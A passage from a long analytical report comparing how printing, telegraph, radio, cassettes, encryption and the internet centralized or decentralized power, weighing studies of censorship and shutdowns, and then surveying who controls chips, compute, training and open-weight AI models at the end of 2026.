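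Some centralization is useful or even necessary. A web address leads to the same site everywhere because the domain name system has a single master list, which an international body called ICANN oversees. Control removed from one place can also reappear in another, as Nottingham points out in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* Cryptocurrencies, for example, spread a ledger of payments across many computers, but a few people often hold much of the money or the computing power that runs the system.

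Nottingham concludes that open standards are necessary for decentralization but not sufficient, and that laws can do what voluntary standards cannot. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with rival services that request it. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced in November 2025 that European users would be able to exchange messages with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Interoperability removes a barrier for newcomers, but it came after WhatsApp had billions of users.

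### Search data and rented servers

Search engines improve with use, because each click helps show which result people wanted. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90 percent of American queries. It made money from this lead by selling advertising, since a search often reveals what somebody wants to buy. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine.

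In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. The order may help rivals build better search engines, but it gives nobody else a say in how Google ranks websites.

Hosting has also become concentrated. Bloggers can still rent space from any of thousands of small firms, as they could in 2005. But a service with millions of users needs computers in many countries and protection against attackers who flood it with junk traffic, so it usually rents from a very large provider. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years earlier. CRN's *Cloud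 Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026, though this figure may not be directly comparable with Synergy's.

These companies compete with one another. By the third quarter of 2026 the cloud market had grown to $168 billion, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's share had fallen three percentage points in a year while Google's had risen three. But a customer who has built a service around one company's tools can't quickly move it to another.

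On October 20, 2025, a fault in the software that kept track of network addresses for an Amazon database in Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of a day. Amazon had plenty of spare machines, but they relied on the same faulty software. The encrypted messaging app Signal was among the services that failed, because it needed Amazon's computers to deliver its messages, even though Amazon could not read them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that a worldwide messaging service had no realistic alternative to the few largest cloud companies.

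A host can also cut off a customer on purpose. In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with them, because Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Apple and Google dropped its app from their stores. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. Competing hosts limited Amazon's power, much as competing jurisdictions had once limited a prince's power over printers.

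### Filters and liable hosts

Governments regained control partly by giving orders to the companies that carry packets. The internet's designers had ensured that routers could forward packets without identifying their purpose, but nothing prevented operators from inspecting the packets. A filter can drop packets bound for a forbidden address, return a false answer when a computer looks up a website's name, or break a connection when a banned word appears. Encryption hides the words but usually not the destination, so a censor who wants to block one page may have to block the whole site.

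China's filter, the Great Firewall, blocked nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites in the mid-2010s. But most Chinese people write on Chinese services, and the government holds those services responsible for what users post, whereas the American law Section 230 protects hosts from that liability. A Chinese site that fails to remove forbidden posts risks a fine or closure, so each site employs its own censors, sometimes as many as 1,000.

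In the early 2010s, Chinese social media was much less concentrated than American social media, with users spread over hundreds of local sites. Commercial concentration makes censorship easier, but the Chinese government could censor users without it because it could punish all the sites, just as Venice's government could inspect all its publishers.

### What Chinese censors removed

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, identified which posts the censors were deleting. Censors read posts by hand and removed most of the forbidden ones within a day, so King and colleagues wrote software to download posts before the censors could remove them. The software collected posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly and found that about 13 percent had disappeared.

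They sorted the posts into 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and found 87 sudden bursts of discussion. They traced each burst to a real event and classified the event by type. Then they calculated:

*Censorship magnitude* = *percent removed during the burst* − *percent removed at other times*

This averaged 27 points for events with "collective action potential", such as protests, crowds or news about people who had organized protests before. It averaged −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

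Whether a post criticized the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being removed. Censors removed about 80 percent of posts about three collective-action events and about 10 percent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, whether the posts supported or attacked the state. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy, but deleted one that praised official compensation for demolished homes and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, they even deleted posts about a rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy it. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they removed at consistently high rates.

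King and colleagues suggest that complaints help the government learn which policies and officials people dislike, while groups that organize without its permission threaten its rule. The evidence for this pattern is strong, but "collective action" is a broad category that includes the arrest of Ai Weiwei, so a post that merely objected to his arrest counts. The software also missed anything that automatic filters stopped before publication or that people were too frightened to write, which probably included the most sensitive criticism. The data come from before Xi Jinping became China's leader in late 2012, so they do not show how much criticism the censors tolerate now.

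### Why free access changed little by itself

Getting around the Great Firewall was fairly easy in the mid-2010s. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a computer abroad, cost at most $25 a month, and some were free. Yet only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for such a tool.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang ran an experiment with well over a thousand university students in Beijing. Starting in 2015, they gave a randomly chosen group free, uncensored internet access for 18 months. Nearly half never used it. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that fewer than 5 percent of the students given access alone used it to read foreign news.

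Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. Chen and Yang (2018), a draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, reports that about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. This suggests that the students had underestimated what they were missing and that fear had not been the main obstacle.

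What the students with access read changed their views. They trusted the Chinese government 21 percent less than students without access did and were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

The news also did not spread far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. If every informed student had three roommates and passed news on at that rate, each would inform about 0.38 others (3 × 0.127), and the chain would soon die out. Khomeini's tapes, by contrast, spread because supporters kept making copies of copies.

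The study could not observe what students told people outside their rooms, so news may have spread further than it measured. Students at Beijing universities are also not typical of China's population. Chen and Yang calculated that if every student received both access and encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population. The government would presumably respond before that happened.

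### Shutdowns and selective access

A government that cannot filter enough online content can shut down the internet. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The organization's full report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), links 125 of the 2025 shutdowns to armed conflict and 64 to protests.

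These totals are a poor measure of scale, since a block on one app can count as much as a national blackout. Access Now attributes only 20 of the 2025 shutdowns to Russia, but says the real number may be in the thousands. The number of countries with shutdowns has grown from 28 in 2016, according to The Wire (2026). Some of that growth may come from better monitoring, because the coalition that reports shutdowns has grown from about 70 organizations to more than 366.

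Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on civil liberties, finds a similar trend. Its latest annual report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), records a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom. Conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free. That figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries this year.

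The largest decline was in Iran. The government cut off nearly all access for 20 days in January 2026 while it killed thousands of people during mass protests. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days. By May, telecommunications companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that gave access to the global internet at five times the usual price and required subscribers to consent to surveillance.

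Shutdowns normally hurt the government too, because banks, businesses and officials need the network. Selective access reduces this harm. Russia tries to limit it with a register of approved services that providers are supposed to keep running during shutdowns, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max, but some of these also failed during the mobile shutdowns of May 2026. Kyrgyzstan created a bottleneck in July 2025 by ordering every provider to send international traffic through one state company.

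Satellite internet offers a way around such bottlenecks, much as foreign radio once did. But unlike a radio receiver, a satellite terminal has to transmit, so police can look for its signal. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024.

Governments have also made it easier to find out who is speaking online. China has required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. Democracies are now introducing age checks to protect children, and these can also make users easier to identify. Australia banned children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025, and platforms had deleted about 5 million accounts by the following March. In one early survey, though, 85 percent of children under 16 said they were still using social media. Platforms may check a user's age from a face scan or an identity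 document, and these records can leak. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity photos of 70,000 users.

In Turkey, where police routinely arrest people for what they write online, parliament passed a bill in April 2026 that would require age checks through the government's identity system. That would connect every social media account to a real name.

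These controls can be reversed. After an uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, who had routinely shut down the internet, Bangladesh had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. But more than 280 journalists there faced politically motivated charges in May 2026, most over coverage that seemed too favorable to Hasina's party.

### Did ordinary users gain influence?

In *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, Schrape recalls that social media enthusiasts in the mid-2000s predicted that the mass media would lose their importance and that audiences would become producers. The technology writer Kevin Kelly predicted in 2005 that by 2015 the average person would write a song, author a book and make a video. Schrape argues that such hopes failed, and that a small number of technology companies have shaped the information age far more than users have.

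Editors and party leaders have lost much of their control over which stories and speakers reach the public. In 2020 a 17-year-old with a phone filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and the video set off protests around the world. In an early 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 54 percent of Americans had recently gotten news from social media or video sites, compared with 50 percent from television. But much of that influence went to a new group of stars. About a fifth of Americans in the same survey had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan in the previous week. Most users still have small audiences, as Hindman found among bloggers in the 2000s.

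The power to speak is therefore still widespread outside the most repressive countries, but the powers to rank posts, remove them and watch their readers are not. Facebook and Twitter both suspended Trump in January 2021, while he was still president. In February 2023, according to the newsletter *Platformer*, Twitter's engineers changed its ranking system to show people many more posts by its new owner, Elon Musk. Musk denied that his posts had received an unusual boost, and outsiders had no reliable way to check.

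The effect of ranking on people's politics is less clear. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for thousands of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. After three months, these users had spent less time on the services and seen different content, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. However, the usual ranking was designed to hold people's attention, and an owner who deliberately used ranking to favor one side might have more effect.

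### Mastodon and Bluesky

Some programmers have tried to divide these powers among more people. Mastodon, which Eugen Rochko released in 2016, is free software for running a social network on thousands of separate servers. Each server's owner sets its rules, and users on different servers can follow one another, as with email. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted the software in 2019, nobody could stop it from using it. But the owners of many other servers blocked Gab, so users on those servers no longer saw its posts.

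Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, separates storing posts from ranking and filtering them. Users can choose a feed that someone else designed, or read the same posts through another company's app. In April 2025, Bluesky hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. Some independent apps did not apply the restriction, so people in Turkey could still read those accounts through them.

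These designs make it easier to leave a service without losing one's contacts, and Bluesky's design also lets users choose how posts are ranked. They have done less to spread ownership. The company behind Bluesky stores the data of nearly all the network's users, and Mastodon's largest server belongs to the organization that develops the software. In August 2025 Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi rather than comply with a state law that required it to check every user's age. Both networks are also small. Mastodon had fewer than a million monthly users in 2025, while Meta's Threads had about 400 million.

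Neither network offers much protection from surveillance, because most posts on both are public and anyone can collect them. People also reach both through ordinary internet providers, so a national shutdown cuts off access to them as completely as it does to Facebook.

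## Which conditions decided the outcomes

Governments can cut off the internet through access providers. Most of the technologies in the earlier cases also had a point where governments could cut them off, though printers, smugglers and programmers sometimes found a way around it. The table compares the eight cases on the conditions that might explain why. Its entries are judgments rather than measurements. The last column counts roughly from the start of public use or, for printing in the Holy Roman Empire, from Luther's protest.

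| Case | Entry cost | Bottleneck | Competing jurisdictions | Ease of watching users | Who wrote the rules | Direction | Time until recentralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in the Empire | Moderate for a press, low per copy | None across the Empire, though some towns had one printer | Many | Low across borders | Cities and princes | Decentralized religious argument | About 40 years, within each territory |
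| Restricted printing | Much the same | Licensed printers and guilds | Few | High where inspectors could enter shops | Sultans, the Church, the English crown | Mostly stayed centralized | Little had spread, except in Venice (about 90 years) |
| Telegraph | Moderate for a message, very high for a line | The wires | Few | High | Companies in the US, governments elsewhere | Centralized | 22 years in the US |
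| Radio | Low to listen, high to broadcast | Frequencies | Few for senders, several for listeners | High for senders, low for listeners | Governments, often with large broadcasters | Centralized | About 8 years in the US |
| Cassettes in Iran | Low | None | Khomeini was abroad | Low | The Shah, who could not enforce them | Decentralized | Months, through broadcasting and not tapes |
| Encryption | Low | None for the software; later, app stores and large services | Many | Low for contents, higher for contacts | US officials, who gave way in 2000 | Decentralized | About 25 years, for the easiest tools only |
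| Early internet | Low | Telephone lines, open by law | Many | Moderate | Engineers and US authorities | Decentralized | About 15 years |
| Platform internet | Very low to post, very high to run a large service | Platforms, app stores, cloud hosts, access providers | Some for companies, few for users | High | Companies and governments | Posting still decentralized; ranking and removal centralized | Already recentralized |

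Nobody can rerun the Reformation without the printing press, so the closest thing to a test is to compare two cases that differ mainly in one condition.

### Rival authorities

German and Ottoman printers could use much the same equipment in the 1520s. A German printer in trouble could move to a neighboring city, but a printer in Istanbul had nowhere comparable to go. Competition between jurisdictions therefore seems to explain the different outcomes, but the two places also differed in script, demand for books and how much rulers relied on religious authorities for legitimacy. A sultan may therefore have had a stronger motive to restrict printing as well as more power to do it.

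Narrower comparisons leave less room for such differences. Venice had much the same publishers before and after 1547, but it lost the foreign support that had let it ignore Rome, and by 1559 it was enforcing Rome's list of banned books. Munich's index reduced the printing of condemned authors inside Bavaria and had no clear effect outside it. Rivalry between the faiths may even have helped rulers who stayed Catholic, since those with Protestant neighbors could presumably bargain harder with the Church. The shift from church to secular building that Cantoni and colleagues found was larger in Protestant regions than in Catholic ones, especially Catholic regions far from a Protestant border.

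A route can stay open because a government is unable to close it or because it chooses not to, so rival authorities are not necessary. Printers opened shops in Birmingham and Chester after 1695 without a foreign prince's protection, because Parliament had let the licensing law lapse. Stated this broadly, the condition risks becoming circular, since anyone can look at a pamphlet that got through and conclude that nobody could have stopped it. The condition explains an outcome only if an observer could have checked it beforehand, for example by counting the borders within reach or reading the law in force.

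### Control of the bottleneck

Commercial broadcasters and amateur radio operators in the United States both needed a license, but amateurs flourished because any citizen could get one. For broadcasters, a federal commission chose who got the best channels, and its discretion over this scarce resource did more to centralize radio than licensing did. Advertisers' interest in a mass audience may also explain some of the difference, since amateurs mostly sent Morse code to one another on wavelengths that few companies wanted at first.

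German radio is a better test, because the government changed while the transmitters stayed much the same. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930, instead of about 18.2 percent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control of the broadcasts, they estimate that the party would have won 41.0 percent without radio, instead of 43.9 percent. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking opponents' meetings in those weeks. But the study compares places with better and worse reception, so nationwide violence would not by itself produce a difference between them.

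Encryption in Britain is a smaller example. The government could put pressure on Apple's encrypted storage because one company ran it, but it cannot do the same with encryption software that people run themselves.

A bottleneck does less harm when its owner has to serve everyone, and the power to refuse service seems to matter more than the number of owners. In a review of *The Master Switch* for The American Prospect, the sociologist Paul Starr points to the early US Post Office, a government monopoly that helped free expression because Congress subsidized the delivery of newspapers whatever their views. The Bell telephone monopoly also had to carry calls without discrimination, and Starr argues that its arrival around 1920 did not reduce free expression. Britain's state telegraph gave rival news agencies the same terms, while Western Union favored one.

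### The internet with and without state filtering

The study of 3G phone networks comes closest to isolating the effect of filtering, since faster mobile service reduced confidence in government only in countries with an uncensored internet. Guriev and colleagues calculate that if governments censor because they are already unpopular, the measured gap between censored and uncensored countries would be smaller than the real one. They also found a similar gap when they classified each country once for the whole decade, so that a government's reaction to falling support could not change its group.

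A more serious difficulty is that every country in the sample that censored the internet also controlled its newspapers and broadcasters more tightly than most, so filtering was one part of a larger system. The students in Beijing who received uncensored access mostly ignored foreign news until someone encouraged them to read it, which suggests removing the filter alone would do less than the comparison between countries implies.

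### Cheap entry, secrecy and early rules

A century before Luther, the Czech reformer Jan Hus also attacked corruption in the Church. The Council of Constance had him burned in 1415. His followers held out in Bohemia for years, but the movement hardly spread beyond Czech speakers. Luther's writings had readers across much of Europe within three years. Cheap printing is a likely reason, though the Hussites' ties to Czech national feeling would have limited their appeal to Germans even if the Hussites had owned presses.

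However, low entry costs did not keep power decentralized. Posting online became easier after 2005, but a few companies gained control over how posts were ranked and which ones were removed.

Secrecy appears helpful but not essential. Iranian tapes were harder to trace than Romanian typescripts and spread more widely, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Russians organized the protests of 2011 partly on VK, where the authorities could see much of what they wrote.

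The content of the rules mattered more than how early they came. The Radio Act of 1927 came early and ended up helping the networks, while the FCC opened telephone lines to other companies' equipment only after AT&T had dominated the industry for decades. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, also credits late intervention, arguing that American antitrust policy opened computing to new firms by separating IBM's products and breaking up AT&T.

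On this evidence, two conditions seem close to necessary for people outside the government and large organizations to gain the power to speak. The tool must be cheap to use, and no hostile authority can be able to control every route to the audience. Competing jurisdictions, a tool with no bottleneck, or a firm rule of equal access can each keep a route open. Secrecy helps, and so does an existing organization that can act on the messages. Neither early rules nor a distributed network layout predicts the outcome. The internet kept its distributed layout while control of its main services became concentrated.

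### How Orwell's and Innis's theories fare

Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons, applied to the cost of sending messages, fits six of the eight cases. It fails for restricted printing, because a press cost much the same everywhere, and it fits only half of the platform internet case. His proviso that somebody may find an answer to the weapon would account for both failures, since a licensing system is an answer to a press. But if any successful form of control counts as an answer, no case could refute the rule. It works better as a claim about odds, which is close to how Orwell put it, since he wrote only that with cheap weapons "the common people have a chance."

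Innis's claim that light media favor centralization explains the outcomes less well. It fits the telegraph and radio, but Luther's pamphlets, Khomeini's tapes and PGP all traveled easily and weakened a central authority. None of the eight cases involves a medium as heavy as clay or stone, so they don't test his claim about heavy media. His idea of a monopoly of knowledge is more useful. Print weakened a class that had mastered Latin, and the internet weakened editors and broadcasters. But the idea gives little indication of who will replace such groups, who included German princes in the case of print and podcasters such as Joe Rogan in the case of the internet.

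### Do technologies open first and close later?

Wu's cycle fits the American telegraph, American radio and the large internet services, where a few companies took control of a field with many entrants within about 20 years. In printing, the order was reversed. The English and Ottoman governments restricted the press early and relaxed their control much later, in England 138 years after the Stationers received their monopoly. The United States likewise treated strong encryption as a weapon before most people had any use for it, and later stopped doing so. Cassettes stayed open until people stopped using them.

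Even the telephone, one of Wu's own examples, began as a closed system. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, describe how independent companies entered after the first Bell patents expired in 1894. Bell had neglected farms and small towns in favor of lines between financial centers. By 1907 the independents had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million, and they still held 45 percent of the market in 1913. Many of them were as commercially minded as Bell, hoped to become monopolists themselves, and opposed any rule that would make them connect with rivals.

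Other industries fit the pattern no better. The Commodore 64, a home computer with a closed design, came out in 1982 and sold more than 17 million units. The Apple II had expansion slots that anyone could use, but Apple went to court to protect its software. The share of American cable channels under common ownership with cable operators fell from half in 1990 to 6 percent by 2009. Time Warner's shareholders lost about $200 billion after it merged with the internet provider AOL, although many observers had expected the combined company to dominate online media.

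Decherney and colleagues also compare Wu's pattern with a nearly opposite one from the economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that firms in a young industry have to make their own parts because nobody sells them. Specialist suppliers appear as the market grows, then disappear when it declines. Early radio stations had to produce their own programs for much the same reason. Since both patterns are plausible, neither should be treated as a law.

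Starr objects that Wu never explains what would make industries swing back and forth, and that "open" and "closed" change meaning from chapter to chapter. For instance, Wu describes two closings of the film industry, but only the first brought a code of censorship. Wu also leaves out the FCC's rules of 1941, which forced RCA to give up one of its two radio networks, the one that became ABC.

Control tended to concentrate where a service became cheaper or more useful as it grew and no rule made its owner deal fairly with rivals. This happened with Western Union, the radio networks and Facebook. Reformation printing was different because a pamphlet from the largest shop was no more useful to its reader than one from a small shop.

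### The trouble with eight famous cases

People remember technologies that seem to have changed history, so a list of well-known cases leaves out most of the failures. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how such a selection can mislead, using a theory about economic growth. Scholars had looked at five fast-growing countries, noticed that all five governments controlled their labor unions, and concluded that this helped growth. Among East Asian countries, labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Geddes examined a wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the figure fell to 7 percent and the relationship turned slightly negative.

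It is easy to make the same mistake with Khomeini's tapes. They are famous because a revolution followed, but cassette recorders were also common in many countries whose governments survived. The table leaves out those countries, as well as television, the photocopier and the post. A random sample would be better, but nobody has a full list of technologies, countries and decades to draw one from. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that researchers have little clear guidance on choosing cases in practice, and that the literature on paired comparison tends to assume they choose systematically from a known population.

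Judging the outcomes afterward also makes it easy to find patterns. Four of the eight cases count as mainly decentralizing. Suppose that some irrelevant condition happens to be present in four cases too. There are 70 ways to choose four cases from eight, so this condition has a 1 in 70 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly. Another 16 arrangements leave just two misfits, one decentralizing case without the condition and one centralizing case with it. A writer who can explain away two misfits will therefore see a match 17 times in 70, or 24 percent of the time. With five such conditions, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one appears to fit is:

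1 − (53/70)⁵ ≈ 0.75

Calling a condition "necessary" requires even stronger evidence. The method of comparing cases in pairs goes back to John Stuart Mill. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists the assumptions it requires: a cause always produces its effect, there are no measurement errors, each outcome has only one cause, and causes do not alter one another's effects. None of these assumptions holds for information technologies. Competing jurisdictions, for example, helped Luther partly because copying was cheap.

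In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends asking how much more likely an outcome is with a condition than without it. Sekhon's example is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions. Geddes had collected cases that refute the theory as a rule without exceptions, but the same data support the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely. Here, calling a condition "necessary" means only that decentralization was rare without it.

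Other causes were at work in the same years. While Luther's pamphlets spread, the emperor was fighting France and the Ottomans and had limited attention for German heretics. Print encouraged literacy, but literacy also created demand for print. Inflation and migration to the cities preceded the Iranian revolution. The best studies of radio and 3G handle such problems much better than any pair in the table, because they compare places within a country. But they measure changes in votes or opinions, which are narrower outcomes than the concentration of power in a whole society.

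### One case, coded twice

Whether the Reformation decentralized power depends on which power one counts. Across the Empire, printing helped decentralize the power to decide doctrine. But within a Protestant territory, the number of independent bodies fell from two, the prince and the Church, to one, which is centralization by the same definition. The evidence from Cantoni and colleagues mainly concerns this second change.

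Before that row was recoded, the table counted printing in the Empire, encryption and the early internet as decentralizing, and all three had many competing jurisdictions. Now only two of them count as decentralizing, and the exception is the case with the most thorough evidence. The table still suggests that people who want to disperse power should preserve rival authorities, but also that they should ask which rival will take over the power the old monopoly loses.

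Neither coding is a mistake. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that debates about bias can stall over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. The best way to avoid this is to specify the power in question, who holds it and the dates before deciding whether a case centralized or decentralized power.

### What survives, and with how much confidence

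Confidence is high that control of a bottleneck can outweigh wide access to a tool. The German radio study, the comparison of filtered and unfiltered internet, and the history of British and American telegraphs all support this conclusion, using quite different methods. Confidence is also high that cheap entry does not always prevent later concentration. The small number of cases matters less here because one clear counterexample is enough, and the internet is one.

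We are moderately confident that many people can gain a public voice only when a tool is cheap to use, and that the tool is harder to suppress where there are rival authorities. The evidence on rivalry comes mostly from early modern printing. Today a website can move abroad, but its readers usually can't, and they still need a local internet provider. It is also moderately likely that groups that are already organized gain more political power from a new medium than groups that aren't. The cases of Iran and Egypt support this, although Nepal's protesters had very little organization and still managed to choose a candidate.

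Services with strong network effects and no duty to deal with rivals may concentrate within about 20 years, but confidence in this forecast is fairly low. The pattern comes from a few mostly American industries, and the interval depends on when one starts counting. The broader claim that information technologies start open and later close has about as many exceptions as examples, so a technology's age is a poor basis for predicting who will control it.

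## Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

Entry costs, bottlenecks and the other conditions from the earlier cases differ from one part of the AI industry to another.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by using thousands of chips to adjust those numbers until it predicts text and solves problems well. Running the finished model means using the numbers to answer a request. Both require processing power, which the industry calls compute. There are therefore four layers to examine: chips and data centers, the training of frontier models, the running of models, and how people use them.

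### Chips and data centers

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. It depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside each processor. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this memory accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components in 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that processors and memory are both in short supply.

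Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to the news agency Xinhua. Four or five customers have accounted for about half of its data-center revenue since 2024, Epoch AI notes. Nvidia has competitors in chip design, including Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company. Most of that compute runs on chips Google designed, but Google needs TSMC to make them.

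Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip by Epoch's estimate, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost at about $41 billion. The five companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, roughly double the year before and more than their operations bring in. They increasingly lease data centers or borrow from private lenders, which spreads the ownership of buildings and equipment but leaves the same few companies deciding how to use them.

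### Training at the frontier

Developers rarely publish their training costs, but their spending on compute gives a rough idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch researcher Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

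Much of that money pays for serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it does the same in 2026, it will spend about $25 billion on research and training. The final training run is only part of this, because developers also run many experiments.

Staying a few months behind the leading AI companies costs far less than staying in the lead. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet the Chinese startup Moonshot AI has come close to matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Followers can copy published methods and avoid approaches that failed, and some may also train on answers from the leaders' models.

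OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, sometimes from rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center and part of another. A compute provider with its own models has a reason to favor them, as Western Union favored the Associated Press. But Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and others, so no single provider can shut it down.

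The five developers with the most AI compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together used about 38 percent of what was in operation at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's middle estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world total. If two companies held a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

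Network effects are weaker for AI models than for messaging apps, because a company that changes models mostly has to adjust its software, while a person who leaves WhatsApp loses contact with friends. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound to its compute contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few newcomers could take on such a risk, but it also gives Anthropic good reason to keep its customers happy.

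### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured Kimi's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, the lag was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

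The gap is wider for some skills, such as cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, compared the best open-weight model of October 2026 with closed models from the spring. The comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Earlier in 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

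The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the three-month figure for Kimi may be too low.

For many purposes a lag of this size hardly matters. A small newspaper that needs to translate documents can download a model about as good as the best one on sale in early September. Downloaded models can also do things that their developers might prefer to prevent. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in Epoch's tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. In June, Uren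 (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress of this kind undercut the case for restricting Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

But a restriction that lasts only a few months can still be useful, because defenders can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Whoever has the best model may gain most of the advantage in a contest over markets, military secrets or scientific discoveries.

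The leaders also have better models than the ones they have made public. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found the recent weaknesses in encryption. Outsiders don't know how far ahead the private models are, so the real lag could be much longer than three months.

### The hardware to run one

Downloading a frontier-scale model is easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If each parameter takes up half a byte, which is a common degree of compression, the model needs:

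3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1,500 gigabytes

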